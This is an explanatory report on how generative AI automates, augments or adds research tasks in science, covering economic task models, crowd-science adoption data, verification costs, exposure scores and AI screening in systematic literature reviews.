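# Which research tasks generative AI automates, augments or adds in science, and how to tell them apart

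## What it means to automate, augment or add a research task

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new content, such as text, computer code or images, in reply to a request. Scientists use it to search the literature, write analysis code, draft papers, suggest hypotheses and prove theorems. It can do a research task in a person's place (automate it), help a person do it (augment it), or create a task that nobody did before (add it). The difference affects how much research a laboratory can produce, what skills its members need and who vouches for the results. One tool often does all three in a single project.

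The best-known generative systems are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text. They write a reply by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or fragment of a word, as *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) explains. Other generative models produce molecules or protein sequences. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses drug discovery to show how generative models differ from predictive ones. Estimating how well a given molecule binds to a protein is a predictive task, while producing a molecule that binds is a generative one. The distinction is loose, since a predictive model that ranks a million candidates also ends up proposing a molecule.

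An agent is a language model that carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), such a system can split a goal into subtasks, look for information, choose and run tools, write and execute code, inspect intermediate results, find errors and change its plan. An early example, Coscientist (2023), combined language models with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. Unlike a user of a plain chatbot, who sees every reply, a person using an agent may see only the last of its many outputs.

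### Jobs, tasks and three labels

Economists who study technology and work treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how a new machine affects each one. An astronomer reads papers, applies for telescope time, classifies images, fits models and responds to referees, and a tool that is excellent at one of these tasks may be useless for another. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) cites a field experiment within a single occupation in which AI greatly improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. Asking whether AI can replace astronomers is therefore a poor place to start. *Automation or Augmentation?*, by Koehler and Sauermann, starts with the sorting of galaxy images, which once took up much of the time of doctoral students and postdocs. Software can now do this alone, given enough training data, and the students and postdocs have moved on to other parts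 of the job.

A research task is a piece of work with its own output, such as a screened list of abstracts or a fitted regression.

- **Automate:** the model does the whole task, and people at most spot-check the output.
- **Augment:** a person still does the task, or answers for each result, and works faster or better with the model.
- **Add:** the model makes worthwhile a task that nobody did before, or its use creates new work for people.

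Whether a task is automated or augmented depends more on who answers for each result than on who does most of the labour. A radiologist who receives a suggested diagnosis and makes the final decision is doing an augmented task, even if the software did most of the image analysis. A team that lets software classify a million galaxies and inspects two hundred of them has automated the task.

Writers on the subject use "augment" in incompatible ways. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a labour-augmenting technology as one that makes workers better at what they already do, as an electric cable stripper does for an electrician. It puts technologies that create new tasks in a separate category, such as fibre optics, which gave electricians something new to install. A patent study quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024) counts any innovation as augmentation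 if it raises the quality or variety of an occupation's output. This includes innovations that may create demand for new expertise, so fibre optics would qualify. Because of these differing definitions, two studies can agree on the facts and still report different amounts of augmentation.

A model can automate a research task even if it is often wrong, provided that a later test can easily reject its bad outputs. For example, a model that proposes candidate materials under these conditions can replace the person who used to propose them. Acemoglu and his co-authors set a standard for automation that is too strict for science. They hold that an automating tool must be nearly flawless, whereas a collaborator need not be, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible. How good a model must be depends on the harm an undetected error would do and on the time and expertise needed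 to check whether an output is right.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The three labels rest on a model of production that Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). In the model, production requires a range of tasks, ordered from N − 1 to N so that people's advantage over machines is greatest at the upper end. Machines can do every task up to a threshold I, and only people can do the tasks above it. Automation raises I. Inventing new tasks raises N, and because the range always has length one, each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom.

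The part of the range left to people alone is N − I. If it starts at 0.6, automation that raises I by 0.1 cuts it to 0.5, and new tasks that raise N by 0.1 bring it back to 0.6. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the cut the displacement effect and the recovery the reinstatement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises output, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that machines cannot do. Automation always lowers labour's share of income, but it can raise or lower the demand for labour, depending on whether the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect. New tasks raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. According to an estimate that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialities that did not exist in 1940.

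All three effects have counterparts in the observatory. Software takes over hours of image sorting from postdocs (displacement). With more images sorted, more questions about them become worth asking, and demand grows for people who can ask those questions and interpret the results (productivity). Someone must also assemble the training images and find out where the classifier fails (reinstatement). Labour economists welcome new tasks because they create demand for human expertise. But for a scientist who wants results, checking a classifier takes time away from research, and a tool that needs a lot of checking may leave less time for research than before.

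Agrawal and colleagues adapt the framework to science but exclude the displacement of scientists as a group. In their version, people still do every task, but only some scientists know how to use AI. Better AI widens the range of tasks on which those scientists can use it, so the gain from a better model grows with the share of scientists who have that expertise. This result depends on the assumption that human judgement will remain hard for AI for about ten years, which they state explicitly but do not try to prove.

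### New research and new human work

"Add" covers two very different things: research that was previously impossible or too expensive, and human work that would not exist without a model.

A study by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), which Agrawal and colleagues describe, is a good example of research that AI added. A defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether an American judge will order detention before trial, but nobody knew which features mattered. The researchers had an algorithm alter mug shots step by step to raise the predicted chance of release. They then showed people the original and altered faces side by side and asked them to name the difference. The two answers that stood out were how well-groomed and how full-faced the defendant was. A person looking through thousands of photographs would probably never notice the second. People still had to put the differences into words,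 so the added study contained an augmented task.

Scale alone can also make an impossible task feasible. GNoME, a model for finding new materials, predicted the stability of more than two million possible crystal structures and picked out 380,000 as stable. But a search can be feasible without being worth doing. Another team used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to screen porous materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics objected that the proposed materials had trouble binding the gas, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more." A team member replied that they had aimed to try out more sophisticated methods, not to identify new materials conclusively. By that account, the project added a method and a list of open problems, but not a set of usable materials.

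New human work is easiest to see after AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Cavalli (2024) found that specialist laboratories responded by hiring more biologists to validate and interpret the predictions. Acemoglu and colleagues would ask whether this is new work, which needs new expertise, or more of the work people already did. Testing a predicted structure with established bench methods is closer to more of the same work. Reading an AI agent's log to find the step where it went wrong needs a skill that few people had reason to learn before. This report counts both as added tasks, because without the model there would be nothing to check.

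### Where one task ends and the next begins

The same use of AI can count as augmentation or automation, depending on how finely a task is divided. Koehler and Sauermann point out that when a person and an AI collaborate on a task, dividing it further yields one subtask for the AI and another for the person, which turns augmentation into automation. For example, a scientist who uses a language model for a literature review is doing an augmented task if the whole review counts as one task. If the review is divided into searching, screening, extracting data and judging what the findings mean, the model may automate the searching and leave the judging to the scientist. Similarly, the fieldwork task of "collecting data on animals" divides into walking until one meets an animal, which is physical work that software cannot do, and naming the species, which is mental work that it often can.

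*The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think the labels "automate", "augment" and "add" are not arbitrary. In its model, the basic unit of work is a step. A person can do a step by hand, do it with AI and review the result, or let AI do it and pass the output straight to the next step. Several AI steps in a row, with one human check at the end, form an "AI chain". The people who organise the work decide where the checks go, and the checks mark where one task ends and the next begins.

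Giving AI a whole chain of steps can be faster even when a person is faster at one of them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an AI attempt plus a human check takes 10 minutes, whether the attempt covers one step or all three, and that the AI succeeds 90% of the time at searching, 50% at extracting data and 90% at summarising. If a person repeats each attempt until it succeeds, the expected time is 10 minutes divided by the chance of success, or about 11 minutes for searching, 20 for extraction and 11 for summarising. A person who can extract the data by hand in 15 minutes should therefore do that step, and the whole job takes about 37 minutes. If the AI instead does all three steps and the person checks only the summary, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.4, and the expected time falls to about 25 minutes.

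The arithmetic assumes that the reader of the summary will notice when the extraction has failed. In research, noticing is often the hardest part, because a wrong number in a fluent summary looks like a right one. If the reader cannot see the failure, chaining saves minutes because errors go uncorrected.

It makes sense, then, to divide research into tasks at the points where one person could hand a finished output to another, such as a list of included studies, a cleaned dataset or a set of referee comments. Smaller tasks would be fragments that nobody would commission or check separately, and larger ones would nearly all count as "augmented". Even with tasks defined this way, each label covers a range on a scale. Doshi and Moore distinguish 20 levels of decision-making authority between a person deciding alone and an AI deciding alone. A task can also move along the scale as models improve,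 so any label needs a date.

### A substitute for the task, a complement to the scientist

Software that takes over a task replaces human effort on that task, but it does not necessarily make the scientist less valuable. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) gives an example from before generative AI. The blog's writer used to walk into the library stacks to find a cited article, but now fetches it online from a desk and checks many more articles as a result. Fetching and checking are complements, so making articles easier to fetch makes it worthwhile to check more of them.

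Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model this in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). A product needs two tasks in equal amounts, so output is the smaller of the two quantities. Specialists are good at task 1, other workers are bad at it, and everyone is equally good at task 2. A specialist with two hours spends one on each task and produces one unit. If AI takes over task 1, the specialist spends both hours on task 2 and produces two units, before subtracting a loss from splitting the work and the price of the AI. If the loss is 10% and the price is 20% of the remaining output, 1.44 units are left.

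Any worker, specialist or not, can now produce that much. Specialists lose the premium their skill commanded, and everyone else can enter the work. London taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps made that knowledge free, drivers' wages fell, and millions of people elsewhere could offer rides. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb put it, one worker's automation is another's augmentation. In a laboratory, a biologist who never learned to program gains as the new drivers did, while a colleague whose standing rested on writing everyone's code loses as the taxi drivers did. A claim that a tool complements "the scientist" is therefore always incomplete until it specifies which scientist.

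### The stages of a research project

Research tasks fall into seven stages.

| Stage | What scientists do | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Find, screen and combine earlier work | A literature review |
| Question | Choose a problem and form hypotheses | A testable hypothesis |
| Design | Choose methods, plan the study, obtain ethical approval | A protocol |
| Data collection | Run experiments, make observations, gather records | A dataset |
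| Analysis | Clean data, write code, fit models, interpret results | Estimates and what they mean |
| Writing | Draft, revise, prepare figures and references | A manuscript |
| Review | Referee, edit and answer criticism | A decision to publish or not |

Other schemes divide the research process differently. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) lists nine stages because it separates ethical approval from design and interpretation from analysis. Agrawal and colleagues' model has four, from generating a question to testing a design. In mathematics, proof replaces data collection and most of analysis.

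Running experiments is the only one of the nine stages in the biomedical scheme that is mainly physical. The other eight consist of handling information, so language models can work on them without a robot. Few projects go through the stages in order. A team may return to its research question after an odd result, or to the study design after a referee's objection.

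## How to classify a task

Every stage of research, including analysis and writing, has some tasks that suit a model and some that do not, so the stage alone does not show whether a model can do a task. Economists and sociologists have therefore proposed judging the task itself by how routine it is, whether anyone can write down how to do it, how much data exists on it, and how hard its mistakes are to find.

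### Routine, cognitive and physical tasks

Older machines and computer programs needed explicit instructions and a stable setting, so they took over routine tasks, in which the same situation always calls for the same response. A model that learns from examples doesn't need explicit instructions, but Koehler and Sauermann expect it to do best at routine tasks, because repetition produces the examples. Because software cannot do physical work, they expect automation in purely cognitive tasks and augmentation in "hybrid" tasks that are both physical and cognitive, such as recording animals in the field.

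Koehler and Sauermann tested these predictions on crowd science, research projects that recruit participants through an open call. Most such projects ask volunteers to do only one task, so a project's traits are close to those of its task. SciStarter, the largest public catalogue of these projects, listed 1,528 in spring 2023. Dropping 230 inactive projects and 31 irrelevant ones left 1,267. Two coders went through each project's website, reports and papers, and sometimes signed up as volunteers. They recorded whether AI automated a task or augmented the volunteers' work on it. They rated how routine each task was on a three-point scale and counted offline work as physical and online work as cognitive. They also noted whether the organisers had "employment goals", which require people to take part, such as teaching volunteers about science or giving them a say in the research.

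Overall, 18% of the projects used AI to automate and 7% used it to augment, including 2.6% that did both.

| Type of project | Share that automate | Share that augment |
|---|---|---|
| Low routine | 28% | 2.2% |
| Medium routine | 14% | 7.9% |
| High routine | 55% | 4.3% |
| Physical | 2.5% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 15% | 9.0% |
| Cognitive | 48% | 4.6% |
| No employment goals | 19% | 7.2% |
| Employment goals | 13% | 6.8% |

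The predictions about automation hold up well. In a regression that includes all these traits and controls for field, size, age and other factors, medium-routine projects were 18 percentage points less likely to automate than highly routine ones, and hybrid projects were 14.5 points less likely than cognitive ones. Projects with at least 10,000 volunteers were 18 points more likely to automate than those with fewer than 1,000, perhaps because they had more money, more training data or more work to hand over. The evidence on augmentation is weaker. With controls, hybrid and cognitive projects do not differ significantly in augmentation, and the platform iNaturalist gives all its projects the same species-recognition tool, so some of the augmentation reflects one platform's decision.

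The 28% in the first row is surprising. Several of these low-routine projects let volunteers solve problems in their own way and use records of what they did to develop better software. Improvised work can therefore be a good source of training data, as routine work is. For example, players of the online game Foldit began by working out the shapes of proteins. Software became better at this, partly by learning from their strategies, and the project now concentrates on designing new proteins.

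Organisers with employment goals automated less than the others and augmented about as much. The gap in automation is 7.2 points and statistically significant before the regression controls for the type of task, but 4.5 points and not significant afterwards, because these organisers tend to run projects with less routine and more physical tasks. They may choose those tasks in order to involve people, or they may find it easier to involve people in them, and data from a single point in time cannot show which. Augmentation need not conflict with employment goals. In the water-monitoring project WaterInsights, for example, volunteers use an AI tool to interpret images of test strips, which improves the data and teaches them to read the results.

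The study is an early draft, and its setting limits what it can show. Volunteers are unpaid, so the projects lack one of the main commercial motives for automation. A project that had replaced all its volunteers would not appear in the sample, and the coders could see only what projects had made public. The data also date from a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so they probably reflect the use of image classifiers more than language models. Sauermann has since repeated the main point, that adoption depends partly on whether an organisation has "human-centered" goals, in ESMT Berlin's *When the public does science* (2025), but without new figures.

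### Tacit knowledge

Dividing tasks into physical and cognitive helps little with language models, since almost everything a researcher does at a desk is cognitive. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) instead sorts social scientists' tasks into four types, based on how codifiable they are and how much tacit knowledge they need. A task is codifiable to the extent that people can break it down into explicit steps. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which questions researchers in a field still care about.

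| Type | Examples | Potential for automation | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: execution | Running regressions, making charts | High | Low |
| D: communication | Drafting prose, answering reviewers | Medium to high | Medium |
| B: planning | Choosing a way to identify causes, making ethical judgements | Medium | High |
| A: formulation | Finding new questions, seeing that a theory is inadequate | Low | Very high |

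Zhang would leave execution to the model and formulation to people. In planning, the model can offer options, but the researcher must take responsibility for the choice. Communication is a "dangerous middle zone", because a model's draft looks good and it takes an expert to spot the subtle errors. One stage of a project can involve several types of task. In analysis, for example, writing the code to compare two regions before and after a new law is execution, so a model can do it. But someone who knows the regions still has to judge whether they would have developed alike without the law.

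The scheme is conceptual, and Zhang did not measure how well models do each type of task. Zhang lists literature synthesis as a task to delegate, with little need for tacit knowledge, but warns elsewhere that models lack knowledge of which findings are credible. The two claims are consistent if searching the literature and judging its findings are separate tasks.

More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether models can acquire tacit knowledge at all. Zhang holds that they can't, because they work with explicit knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues are less sure. They argue that early AI programs disappointed because programmers had to state the rules, whereas a model that learns from examples may absorb know-how that nobody has stated. Foldit supports their argument, since software could learn from its players' strategies without the players having to explain them. But some know-how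 leaves no record to learn from. In Zhang's example, a sociologist writing about residential segregation needs to know whether the leading scholars would find a particular angle interesting or tired. People learn that from years of conferences and rejected papers. A need for tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when that knowledge has left no trace in the data.

### Plentiful and sparse data

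Agrawal and colleagues base their own test mainly on data. Models interpolate, so they do best on cases that resemble many earlier ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says a scientific problem is suitable for AI when it has too many possible combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success to train the model on, and enough data, real or simulated. Predicting protein shapes met all three conditions. Agrawal and colleagues see a smaller role for AI in theoretical physics, because a theorist who invents a hypothesis from first principles may have no data for a model to interpolate from.

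They argue that science depends on judgement where data is sparse. Judgement here means the ability to see what a fact or a possibility signifies in its context. For example, an economist might study a natural experiment, an event that affects some people and not others almost at random. The economist has to decide whether it is credible to treat the event as random. Each event has its own history, and there is no large collection of past cases with known answers on which to train a model.

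The amount of data a model needs has changed quickly, however. Agrawal and his co-authors illustrate sparse data with the ARC puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples of one grid turning into another. Leading models struggled to exceed 9% in early 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5%. On a harder version, scores fell back to low single digits in 2025, but by January 2026 the best system solved 54.2%, against a human baseline of 60%. The economists still expect people to keep an advantage across the wide range of subjects that call for judgement. Given these scores, a model may succeed at a task even when data is sparse, so it is worth testing before relying on it or ruling it out.

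The need for a clear measure of success will probably last longer. Without one, developers have nothing to train the model on, and users cannot tell whether it has done the job.

### The cost of checking and of missed errors

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating rises with the task's difficulty and falls as machines improve. The cost of verifying depends on people's expertise and on how long mistakes take to show. People can verify a task only if the cost of doing so stays below a budget, which depends on who is liable for mistakes and who insures against them. Two tasks that are equally easy for a model can therefore deserve different labels. For example, a programmer can check new code within seconds by running it on a problem with a known answer, but a forecast of a drug's effects after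 ten years can't be checked until then.

Zhang makes a stronger claim, called the "verification gap", that people who took no part in producing an output cannot reliably verify it, because verification takes the same expertise as production. This is convincing for some tasks but too strong as a general rule. A researcher who has never coded interviews by hand would struggle to judge whether a model has found the right themes. But a chemist can test whether a molecule binds to a protein without being able to invent the molecule, and proof-checking software can confirm a proof that its user could never have found. The gap is widest where the only way to check an output is to do the work again. In those tasks, a model saves little time unless people check only a sample, which leaves some errors in place.

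How much those errors matter depends on whether someone will catch them later. When a team screens abstracts for a literature review, an irrelevant paper kept by mistake takes only a few minutes to deal with, because someone will read the full text and reject it. But if the team discards a relevant paper, they may never see it again, and the review may reach a wrong conclusion with no sign that anything is missing. A model with a low overall error rate can therefore still be a bad choice if most of its errors are relevant papers it discarded.

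### Exposure scores

Applying these tests takes time and knowledge of each task, so economists who want to compare thousands of tasks often use an exposure score instead, an estimate of how far AI could cut the time a task takes at equal quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, describe the usual method, which goes back to work by Eloundou and colleagues. A language model reads a short description of the task and gives it one of four labels:

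- **E0:** AI cannot cut the time by at least half.
- **E1:** a general AI system can do so on its own.
- **E2:** it can do so only with additional software built around it.
- **E3:** it can do so only if it can also process images or video.

Researchers then turn the labels into scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 and average them over a job, weighting each task by its share of the work. If tasks with a score of 1 make up 30% of a technician's work, tasks with a score of 0.5 make up 20%, and the rest score 0, the job's exposure is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4.

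A high score does not show whether a task is automated or augmented, because a task that takes half as long may still need a person to answer for every result. Mouchel and his co-authors raise a more basic objection, that the labels are a model's guesses about what models can do. They labelled 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They then changed only the model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and more than 20% of the labels changed.

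To fix this, they collected more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts and gave the model the relevant ones as evidence with each task. Changing the temperature then altered fewer than 1.6% of the labels. Where the two methods disagreed, human annotators and other language models chose the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. The new scores also correlated better with a measure of how people use Anthropic's model Claude, although the correlation rose by only 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model. Stable labels can still be wrong, and usage is an imperfect standard because a task that AI could do will look unexposed if nobody has used AI for it yet.

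A more direct approach is to have models do the tasks and ask people who know the work to rate the results. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks, using 41 language models and over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. The workers scored each output from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. The paper counts scores of 4 to 6 (useful after editing) as augmentation and scores of 7 or more (no editing needed) as potential automation. Overall, 60% of the outputs scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's. In the life, physical and social sciences, where the tasks took people 16 hours on average, 54.8% scored at least 7.

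These figures understate what current models can do, since the newest ones in the study date from the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to over 70% in little more than a year. In other ways, the study makes the models look better than they are. It included only tasks for which GPT-4 predicted a time saving of at least 10%. Each prompt contained all the information needed, which is rare in a laboratory, and raters can miss errors in fluent text.

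If 40% of outputs are unusable and nobody knows which ones, someone has to read them all. A success rate of 60%, even if the rate is accurate, therefore does not mean that 60% of the work is ready for automation.

### What researchers accept

Researchers may also refuse to hand over a task that a model does well. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed a survey that the publisher of *Nature* ran in May and June 2025. In it, 3,785 doctoral students in the natural sciences, engineering and medicine said how comfortable they were using AI for five tasks. About 52% were comfortable using it to summarise the literature and 43% to keep track of new papers. Only about 30% were comfortable using it to write an article, design experiments, or collect and analyse data, and 45% to 50% were uncomfortable with each of these.

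A statistical method that groups people by their patterns of answers gave four profiles. The largest, a "division of labour" profile, covers the 44% of students who are fairly comfortable with AI for reading and less so for the rest. Another 34% are uncomfortable with nearly everything, 16% are comfortable with nearly everything, and 7% mostly answered "don't know". But a third of the largest group are comfortable using AI to write an article and a quarter are neutral, so many are hesitant rather than opposed.

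The students' views match Zhang's scheme on literature work but not on data analysis, which Zhang considers among the safest tasks to delegate. Part of the gap may arise because the survey question combined analysing data with collecting it. Students also have a reason to do analysis themselves regardless of the quality of the output, because they are learning how to do it. Angelini and Lyrvall raise this possibility but cannot test it, because the survey measured students' comfort and not their reasons. The respondents also volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for doctoral students in general.

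### A decision rule

The tests can point in different directions. Screening abstracts is routine, cognitive work with plenty of data, yet a missed study can be costly. The following rule, which is this report's own synthesis, puts the considerations on one scale. Let V be the value of having the task done, and compare it with three costs:

- **H:** the cost of doing the task by hand.
- **M:** the cost when a person works with a model and answers for each result.
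- **A:** the cost when a model does the task and people make spot checks.

Each cost includes the expected cost of errors, which is the number of errors likely to remain multiplied by the harm each one does. If V is greater than H, people would do the task even without a model. The task then stays with people if H is the lowest of the three costs, is augmented if M is the lowest, and is automated if A is the lowest. If V is less than H but greater than M or A, the model has added a task. If V is less than all three, the task is not worth doing.

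Routine work and plentiful data lower the number of errors in M and A. M and A also include the time people spend on checking, which can be estimated from surveys of scientists. If an organiser wants volunteers to learn, or a supervisor wants a student to, the value of that learning reduces H. It also reduces M if the person still learns when using the model, but it does not reduce A. This makes automation less attractive, which is consistent with what Koehler and Sauermann found.

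Suppose a team must screen 3,000 abstracts for a review worth 500 hours of the team's time. Two people read each abstract at a minute per reading, which takes 100 hours. The other numbers are invented, and measured error rates differ from one review to another. Sixty of the abstracts describe relevant studies, and the two readers miss two of them. If a model replaces the second reader, the work takes 55 hours, including setting up the model and settling disagreements, and the team misses three studies. If the model screens alone, the work takes 15 hours, 10 for setup and 5 for a spot check of 300 abstracts, and the team misses six studies. The best choice depends on how much harm each missed study does, measured in hours of work.

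| Harm per missed study | H | M | A | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 110 | 70 | 45 | Automate |
| 20 hours | 140 | 115 | 135 | Augment |
| 50 hours | 200 | 205 | 315 | By hand |

The model is equally accurate in all three rows. Automation has the lowest total in hours when a missed study counts as a loss of less than about 13 hours, and working by hand has the lowest total when it counts as a loss of more than 45. A quick survey of a field for a grant application might belong in the first row, and a review that doctors will use to choose a treatment might belong in the last.

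In practice the team would not know that the model had missed six studies. A random sample of 300 abstracts has a slightly better than even chance of containing none of the six, so finding no missed studies in it would prove little. To estimate A properly, the team would need a larger sample or a set of abstracts whose right answers it already knows.

Now suppose the team wants to map a whole field, which means screening 300,000 abstracts. Reading each one twice would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. The map is worth 4,000 hours to the team, and a missed study counts as a loss of only one hour, because a single gap hardly changes the map. With the same error rates as before, H is 10,200 hours and M is about 5,800. For A, setup still takes 10 hours, a spot check of 3,000 abstracts takes 50, and the 600 missed studies add 600, for a total of 660. The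 map is worth less than H and M but more than A, so screening for it is an added task, one that the model does almost alone. If the map were worth 12,000 hours to a large funding agency, V would exceed H, and the screening would count as automated for that agency.

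## Literature review

Screening abstracts is one step of a systematic review, in which reviewers set the rules for finding and selecting studies in advance so that others can repeat the work. They search databases, screen the results, extract data from the remaining studies, judge how likely each study's design is to have biased its results, and combine the findings. Such reviews guide medical treatment and public policy, but they are slow. In a review of computer simulations of COVID-19, extracting data from 536 papers took about a year even with specialised software, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026).

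A language model can attempt all of these steps. AgentSLR, the system in *Automating Systematic Literature Reviews in Epidemiology with Agentic AI* (2026), runs them all, from search to written report. But the case for trusting a model is much stronger at some steps than at others.

### Searching

Reviewers turn a question, such as whether exercise helps people with back pain, into a long query of synonyms and subject headings, which they run in several databases. A model can draft that query in seconds. An agent can also run the searches, read the results and search again with other terms.

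*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of research on keeping medical guidelines current, concludes that models write valid queries but cannot yet retrieve studies on their own as reliably as a systematic review requires. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, refers its authors to similar guidance from March 2026, called RAISE, which accepts search agents such as Undermind and Elicit for exploring a literature early on but not for formal retrieval. Anyone can rerun a written query, whereas an agent's results depend on the databases it can reach and on what its user tells it along the way. Search errors are also hard to discover, because a study that the search misses never reaches the screeners and so is not counted in tests of screening.

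### Screening

To screen a record, a model receives the review's inclusion criteria and the record's abstract, and answers "include" or "exclude". Records that pass go through a second round of screening based on the full text. Two measures of a screener's performance are sensitivity, the share of relevant records it keeps, and specificity, the share of irrelevant records it rejects.

Suppose a search for trials of a flu drug returns 1,005 records, of which five are relevant. A strict screener keeps four of the five and rejects 990 of the 1,000 others, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. A lenient screener keeps all five but rejects only 900 of the others, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%. The strict screener makes 11 errors and the lenient one 100. If it takes ten minutes to read and reject a paper, the lenient screener gives the team 15 more hours of reading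 than the strict one.

Suppose the five trials are equally large, and the drug shortened the illness by 3, 2, 2 and 1 days in four of them but lengthened it by 3 days in the fifth. The average benefit is one day. If the strict screener misses the fifth trial, the average rises to two days and doctors will think the drug is twice as good as it is, which is a serious error to accept for the sake of saving 15 hours.

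*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) reports the best-known comparison with human reviewers. It tests otto-SR, a system built to screen studies, extract data and assess bias. Otto-SR and graduate-level researchers screened 32,357 records from five published reviews. Sensitivity was 96.7% for otto-SR and 81.7% for the researchers, while specificity was similar, at 97.9% and 98.1%. Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update an issue of Cochrane reviews (12 reviews, 146,276 records). This took two days, according to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page by a librarian. Otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies in about three-quarters of the reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, against 64 in the originals, although newer publications may account for some of the difference.

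The human benchmarks in this comparison may be unreliable. The screening test treated the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts as correct, so if otto-SR kept a relevant study that they had overlooked, this would count as an error. The human score of 81.7% also looks low for a proper screening process. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* collected earlier measurements, in which individual screeners caught 47% to 90% of relevant studies but pairs missed at most about 1%. Screening in pairs is the recommended practice, so the humans in this comparison may have performed worse than a careful review team would.

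In *Right tool, right job*, Cochrane's guide to deciding against an AI tool, Flemyng lists as a reason not to proceed that only the developers' own studies support a tool's performance claims. Otto-SR's results come from its developers, and the librarian at UBC Wiki could not assess the tool because it was not publicly available.

Independent tests in 2026 found weaker performance. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to belong in its review. Of the main reports of included studies, 79% ranked in the top 15%. But people would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find all the main reports, and 96% to find all the supplementary ones, such as protocols and interim findings. Both figures depend entirely on the lowest-ranked reports, which a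 better prompt might have moved up. Ranking a long list is also a different task from deciding whether each abstract meets a set of criteria, which may explain part of the gap with otto-SR.

Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, tested a model's include-or-exclude decisions on two questions about liver disease. Sensitivity was 93% on one and 86% on the other. The model screened the first set of records in 3 hours, compared with an estimated 62 for people. People still had to judge every record that the model kept or marked as ambiguous, so the time saved is less than these figures suggest. Because so few of the records were relevant, the 93% has a confidence interval from 66% to 100%, and it gives little indication of how many relevant studies another review would miss.

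*Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a scoping review of AI in health economics, found that the results of AI screening vary more between literature reviews than between models. In one study it covers, with 22,665 citations, sensitivity ranged from 81% to 97% and specificity from 26% to 80%. A model's good score on one review is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the next, and a team needs to test the model on its own records. The scoping review recommends using a model as a second screener, with a person settling disagreements.

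The protocol *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders* has two people screen a random 10% of the records before two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, help with the rest. Each model must agree with the people at least 90% of the time, and the models must agree with each other at least 95% of the time. People then verify the models' output. Models could meet these thresholds without finding any relevant records. If 1% of the records were relevant, two models that rejected everything would agree with the people 99% of the time and with each other every time. The team also plans to measure sensitivity, but the protocol does not make this a condition for going ahead.

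Cochrane's own trial uses a better rule. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* describes how Cochrane will compare AI tools with human-only work in real reviews. Cochrane chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. According to Flemyng, the researchers will drop a tool if its screening sensitivity falls below 80%, or if even the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. They set no minimum specificity for abstracts and a minimum of only 50% for full texts. The researchers in the otto-SR test, whose sensitivity was 81.7%, would have narrowly cleared the 80% limit. Flemyng adds that reviewers have not yet agreed on what counts as "good enough".

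### Extracting data

For each study in a systematic review, reviewers fill in a form with details such as the number of patients, the dose and the outcomes. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, as *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) explains. A language model can fill in the same form from the study's PDF.

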